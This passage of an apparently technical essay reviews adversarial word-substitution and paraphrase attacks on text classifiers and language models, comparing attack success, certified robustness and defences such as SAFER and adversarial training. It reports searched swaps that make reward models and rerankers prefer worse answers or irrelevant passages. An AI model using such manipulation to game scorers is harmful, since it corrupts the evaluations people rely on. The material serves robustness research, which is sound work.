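| Accuracy, BiLSTM | 91.23% | 82.47% | 84.43% |
| Accuracy, BERT | 92.27% | 89.60% | 90.50% |
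| PDP attack success, BiLSTM | 98.9% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| PDP attack success, BERT | 89.9% | 65.0% | 84.5% |
| Certified against one swap, BiLSTM | 84.41% | 64.00% | 43.10% |
| Certified against one swap, BERT | 87.34% | 80.00% | 28.57% |

The prediction holds for both sets of film reviews. BERT was the more accurate classifier, PDP fooled it less often, and more of its texts were provably safe against any single swap. On IMDb, though, the two classifiers' accuracies differ by only one percentage point, while the rates at which PDP fooled them differ by nine, so accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

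On SNLI the result is reversed. BERT was six points more accurate than the BiLSTM, but PDP, TextFooler and SemPSO all fooled BERT more often. After the PDP attack, BERT was right on about 14% of texts and the BiLSTM on about 20%. PDP can't be the cause, because certification tries every possible swap and gives the same ranking at every distance from one swap to four.

Yet Yang and colleagues also report that BERT had the better robustness scores (PR) on all three tasks. *Word Level Robustness Enhancement* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports results at a lower threshold, counting the texts for which more than two thirds of the altered versions still got the correct label. On SNLI, that was 96.96% of texts for BERT and 85.95% for the BiLSTM.

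BERT's higher accuracy alone doesn't explain this, because the sample seems to exclude texts that BERT mislabelled from the start. On MR, 98.88% of sentences passed the same threshold, well above BERT's accuracy.

For long reviews, PR and attack success cover texts at very different distances from the original. That can't explain the SNLI result, because the altered sentence there has only eight words on average. A limit of 25% therefore allows two swaps, and both measures cover the same small set of texts. The difference between them must come from how the failures are spread.

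Suppose a sentence has five replaceable words with five synonyms each, which gives 276 versions with at most two swaps. If one particular swap always fools the classifier, 21 of the 276 versions contain it, and PR is 0.92 even though an attacker needs only that one swap. With four such swaps, each at a different position, PR would still be 0.72, above the two-thirds threshold.

One classifier can score well on PR yet have a few failures near almost every sentence, while another has no failures near many sentences but a great many near the rest. An attacker succeeds more often against the first, even though randomly chosen synonyms cause more failures in the second. BERT and the BiLSTM seem to differ in this way on SNLI.

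Generalisation error is a probability, so the on-manifold account is mainly about the total probability of the failures. That total doesn't determine whether a given sentence has at least one failure nearby. PR is the closer measure of the total, although it weights all synonyms equally, and it improved with accuracy. The SNLI result therefore doesn't refute the account, but it shows that the account doesn't strictly imply that more accurate models are harder to attack. This also limits how much the film-review results can support the account.

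Another possibility is that BERT was sometimes right to change its answer. Suppose the first sentence says that a woman is eating a pie, and a swap changes "pie" to "ham" in the second. The second sentence no longer follows from the first, so a good classifier should change its answer. Yang and colleagues' definition would still count this as a successful attack, so a better classifier could look easier to fool.

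Two classifiers are too few to establish a trend. Nguyen and Luu tested three, all of the same general type. On Yelp reviews, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa had accuracies of 95.28%, 96.23% and 96.64%, which TextFooler reduced to 10.5%, 14.0% and 20.1%. The models ranked in the same order under PWWS and BERT-Attack. But on IMDb, TextFooler reduced all three to between 1.0% and 2.3%, and RoBERTa did worse than BERT, which had been less accurate before the attack.

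The models in these comparisons differ in design and training data as well as accuracy. A cleaner test would be to train one network on more and more text and attack it at each stage, as Stutz and colleagues did with images. Nobody seems to have done this for word substitution.

### Training on synonyms

Training with on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error on images. The same should happen with text if word swaps produce sentences that people might write and that keep the original label, because those sentences are extra ordinary training data.

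Defences against word substitution give a rough test. ASCC and DNE train a classifier on vectors that lie between the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. SAFER is a form of randomised smoothing that votes over copies of a text with random synonyms swapped in. Nguyen and Luu measured how accurate BERT was on unaltered texts with each defence in place:

| Defence | IMDb | News stories | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
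| None | 92.15% | 94.39% | 95.28% |
| ASCC | 88.48% | 91.57% | 91.46% |
| DNE | 89.97% | 94.09% | 93.97% |
| SAFER | 92.26% | 94.42% | 95.39% |

ASCC also lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa and XLNet on all three datasets. SAFER's gains with BERT are too small to mean much, and its effect on the other two models ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 0.9. DNE did better with RoBERTa than with BERT, raising RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb from 93.24% to 94.20%.

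*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared some of the same methods on six other datasets, again with BERT. SAFER's accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below that of plain fine-tuning, and on three datasets it was slightly higher. DNE lost accuracy on all six. Its worst result was on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where accuracy fell from 84.40% to 73.04%.

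SAFER looks much worse in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.68% to 88.00% on IMDb and from 86.77% to 67.00% on SNLI. They took their candidate words from HowNet, whose loose synonyms are especially likely to change the answer in SNLI.

How many words are replaced probably matters too. SAFER replaces every word that has a synonym, whereas Huang and colleagues' own defence changes at most a quarter of the words before each vote. It first swaps some of the rarer words for common ones. It lost only 0.28 points on IMDb and 2.87 on SNLI. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for classifiers of medical papers. Replacing 30% of the eligible terms with synonyms had a limited effect, but performance kept falling as the share rose to 50% and 100%.

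The loss of accuracy with ASCC counts very little against the on-manifold account. Most of the vectors ASCC trains on don't correspond to any word, so it doesn't test what happens when a classifier learns from more natural text.

Training on altered texts can lower accuracy in several ways, even when the substitutes are real words. Some swaps change the correct label, so training teaches the classifier something false. Others keep the label but use rare words. A training set full of rare synonyms has a different mix of texts from the test set, so the classifier may do slightly worse on common wording. This second kind of loss can occur even if every altered text is on the manifold.

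A gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because training on disturbed inputs can evidently help for reasons unrelated to whether the inputs are natural. FreeLB, a method that makes small, deliberately harmful changes to word embeddings during training, beat plain fine-tuning on all six of Wang and colleagues' datasets, by between 0.06 and 1.86 points, even though its altered embeddings don't correspond to any text.

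The most direct test is to retrain models on the texts that attacks produce. When Huang and colleagues did this, BERT's accuracy fell by 1.6 points on MR, 2.7 on IMDb and 4.2 on SNLI. The BiLSTM lost more than two points on both MR and IMDb and nothing on SNLI. These results are evidence against the strong claim that such attacks produce ordinary, correctly labelled text, and they agree with readers' judgments of texts from SemPSO, which also uses HowNet.

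The search may be to blame, because it favours bad swaps that happen to move the classifier's confidence. Huang and colleagues have some evidence on this from a variant of their method, in which they drew random altered versions of each training text. If the classifier labelled no more than two thirds of a text's versions correctly, they added misclassified versions to the training set. They compared this with adding texts from an attack, using two classifiers and two datasets, with their voting defence in place throughout.

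Accuracy on unaltered texts was 1.4 points higher with the random versions in one of the four cases and 0.15 to 0.76 points lower in the other three, so neither method was clearly better. Attack success was lower with the random versions in all eight comparisons, although each used only 200 texts and some of the differences were small. The random variant also added fewer examples, and only near texts where the classifier was already weak, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing swaps at random rather than by search.

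In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied newer models that score texts instead of labelling them. Retrievers find passages relevant to a query, rerankers order those passages, and reward models grade a chatbot's answers. They trained some models on paraphrases and others on token swaps chosen using the model's gradients, a method called HotFlip. The first three columns below give average performance on ordinary tasks, from 0 to 100. The last gives the success rate of HotFlip attacks on the reward model.

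| Extra training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model | Attack success on reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 95.3% |
| Paraphrases | 57.3 | 62.3 | 62.7 | 94.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 68.3% |

Training on paraphrases improved ordinary performance slightly in two of three cases and barely affected the attack. Training on word swaps found by search left ordinary performance about the same and gave the reward model real protection. Tamber and colleagues also report that both kinds of training lowered the models' loss on held-out data. But they chose the training strength partly to minimise that loss, so the scores in the table are a fairer test.

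This is roughly what we would expect if attacks find rare errors. A few natural paraphrases would rarely include such an error, so training on them couldn't remove many. Removing errors that users rarely meet would also hardly change ordinary performance. But the off-manifold account fits just as well, since fixing errors outside natural text shouldn't change ordinary performance either. Many of HotFlip's swaps probably are outside natural text, because it does nothing to preserve meaning.

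Adding more searched examples also has diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues gave BERT up to four adversarial versions of each training sentence, all with the original label. Its robustness improved, then levelled off at around three or four versions.

### Newer models and ordinary rewording

Most recent tests of large language models use paraphrases that were not chosen to cause errors. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions in several ways and tested 13 models on them. They took each model's most likely answer, so any change came from the wording, not chance. The table gives some results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

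| Model | Right on original wording | Average over all wordings | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 51.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.4% | 21.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

The values in the first two columns are close. For these models, the original wording is about as hard as any other, which makes sense if it is just one of many ways people might have asked the question.

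The last column is much lower. Of the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly in their original wording, it got 43% wrong in at least one other wording. The share was 23% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for the largest Qwen3 model with reasoning. The rewordings read like questions people would ask, so these failures are much more likely to be ordinary generalisation errors than most failures on TextFooler's rewordings. They are also less common in better models, as the on-manifold account predicts.

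Faulty rewordings may have caused some of these failures. When people checked a sample, they agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If each question had five rewordings and 5% of rewordings were faulty, 23% of questions would have at least one faulty version. Faulty rewordings won't always change whether the model is right, but they could account for a good part of the gap for the best models. The figures with and without reasoning cover different numbers of questions (275 and 388 for Qwen3 32B), so that comparison is approximate.

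In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment of the same type. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five rewordings by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, likely because several of them had almost identical scores on every test, close to the 25% that guessing would give. They had probably picked the same option every time, which would make their answers perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy.

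Most of the models in this experiment did somewhat worse on the rewordings than on the original questions. Faghih and colleagues found the same for all 13 models they tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with drops of 3.3 to 6.4 points. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen the original questions during training. The original wording would then be easier than a typical new one, and test error would underestimate the generalisation error. Their evidence is weak. Older tests tended to have more models that did worse on rewordings, but with only six tests the trend was not statistically significant.

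Other studies find modest average losses. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing reduced the accuracy of Gemma3-12B on questions about social bias from 82.45% to 81.99% or 81.37%, depending on the method. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports larger losses, of 6 to 10 points, on school science questions for two models with about 7 billion parameters.

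Random synonym swaps seem to do more damage than paraphrases. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested a language model that marks students' answers. Paraphrasing the answers barely changed its marks, but random synonym swaps reduced their reliability more than typing errors or any other change tested. In two cases the researchers examined closely, the model marked an answer wrong after a swap altered its meaning or broke its grammar.

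This is some further evidence that people don't reword a sentence by picking each synonym at random, independently of the others, because synonyms picked that way often don't fit together as the words of a paraphrase do.

### Newer models and searched rewording

The few results from attacks that use a search are very different. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model from 2024, to classify one-sentence film reviews from SST-2. It labelled 93.47% of them correctly, but TextFooler reduced this to 5.66%. In the same experiment, BERT went from 92.09% to 6.32%. Although Qwen2.5 is six years newer than BERT, it was only a little over a point more accurate and no more resistant to TextFooler. PWWS was slightly less effective against Qwen2.5 than against BERT, leaving them with 16.91% and 13.78% accuracy respectively.

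However, this test used TextFooler's default rules, and most of TextFooler's successes against BERT disappeared when Morris and colleagues tightened the rules on synonyms. If most of the swaps that fooled Qwen2.5 were just as loose, we can learn little from the 5.66% about its ordinary generalisation errors. Nobody seems to have run the strict version on both models, which would be a much better test of whether Qwen2.5 has fewer natural failures.

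Tamber and colleagues used a language model to suggest words that fit the context, then searched for combinations that would raise a bad text's score. Without extra training, their reranker, built on Qwen3-0.6B, put an irrelevant passage first in 93.8% of cases. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, preferred a worse answer in 99.3%. But the search could take up to 512 steps. It always fooled the retriever, and needed 34 steps on average to do so. The final passages may therefore have had little in common with the originals. The results show that the models' scores are easy to manipulate, but not that changing a few synonyms is enough to cause errors.

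Trying a few rewordings and keeping the worst falls between random rewording and a full search. In one comparison in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), where the small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the paraphrases, a single paraphrase caused failures on 84 questions, and at least one of five did so on 182. The "right on every wording" column for TruthfulQA also comes from this kind of search, with very few rewordings. A full search would presumably find more failures, so the figures in that column probably overestimate the accuracy that would remain after one.

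No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the same large language model on both random and searched swaps from the same candidate sets, as Mozes and colleagues did with RoBERTa in 2020. For newer models, the random tests mostly use general-purpose models that answer questions, while the searched tests use models fine-tuned to classify or score texts. The on-manifold account predicts the contrast between small average losses under random swaps and near-total defeat under searched ones, but differences between the models, tasks and synonym rules could also produce it.

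The account suggests a sharper test. If errors are scattered fairly evenly and simply become rarer as models improve, attacks on short texts should start to fail well before attacks on long ones. Suppose a better model cuts the share of versions that fool it from one in a thousand to one in a million. The sentence with ten replaceable words has 60 million versions, so about 60 would still fool the model. A short SNLI sentence with 276 permitted versions would most likely have none that do.
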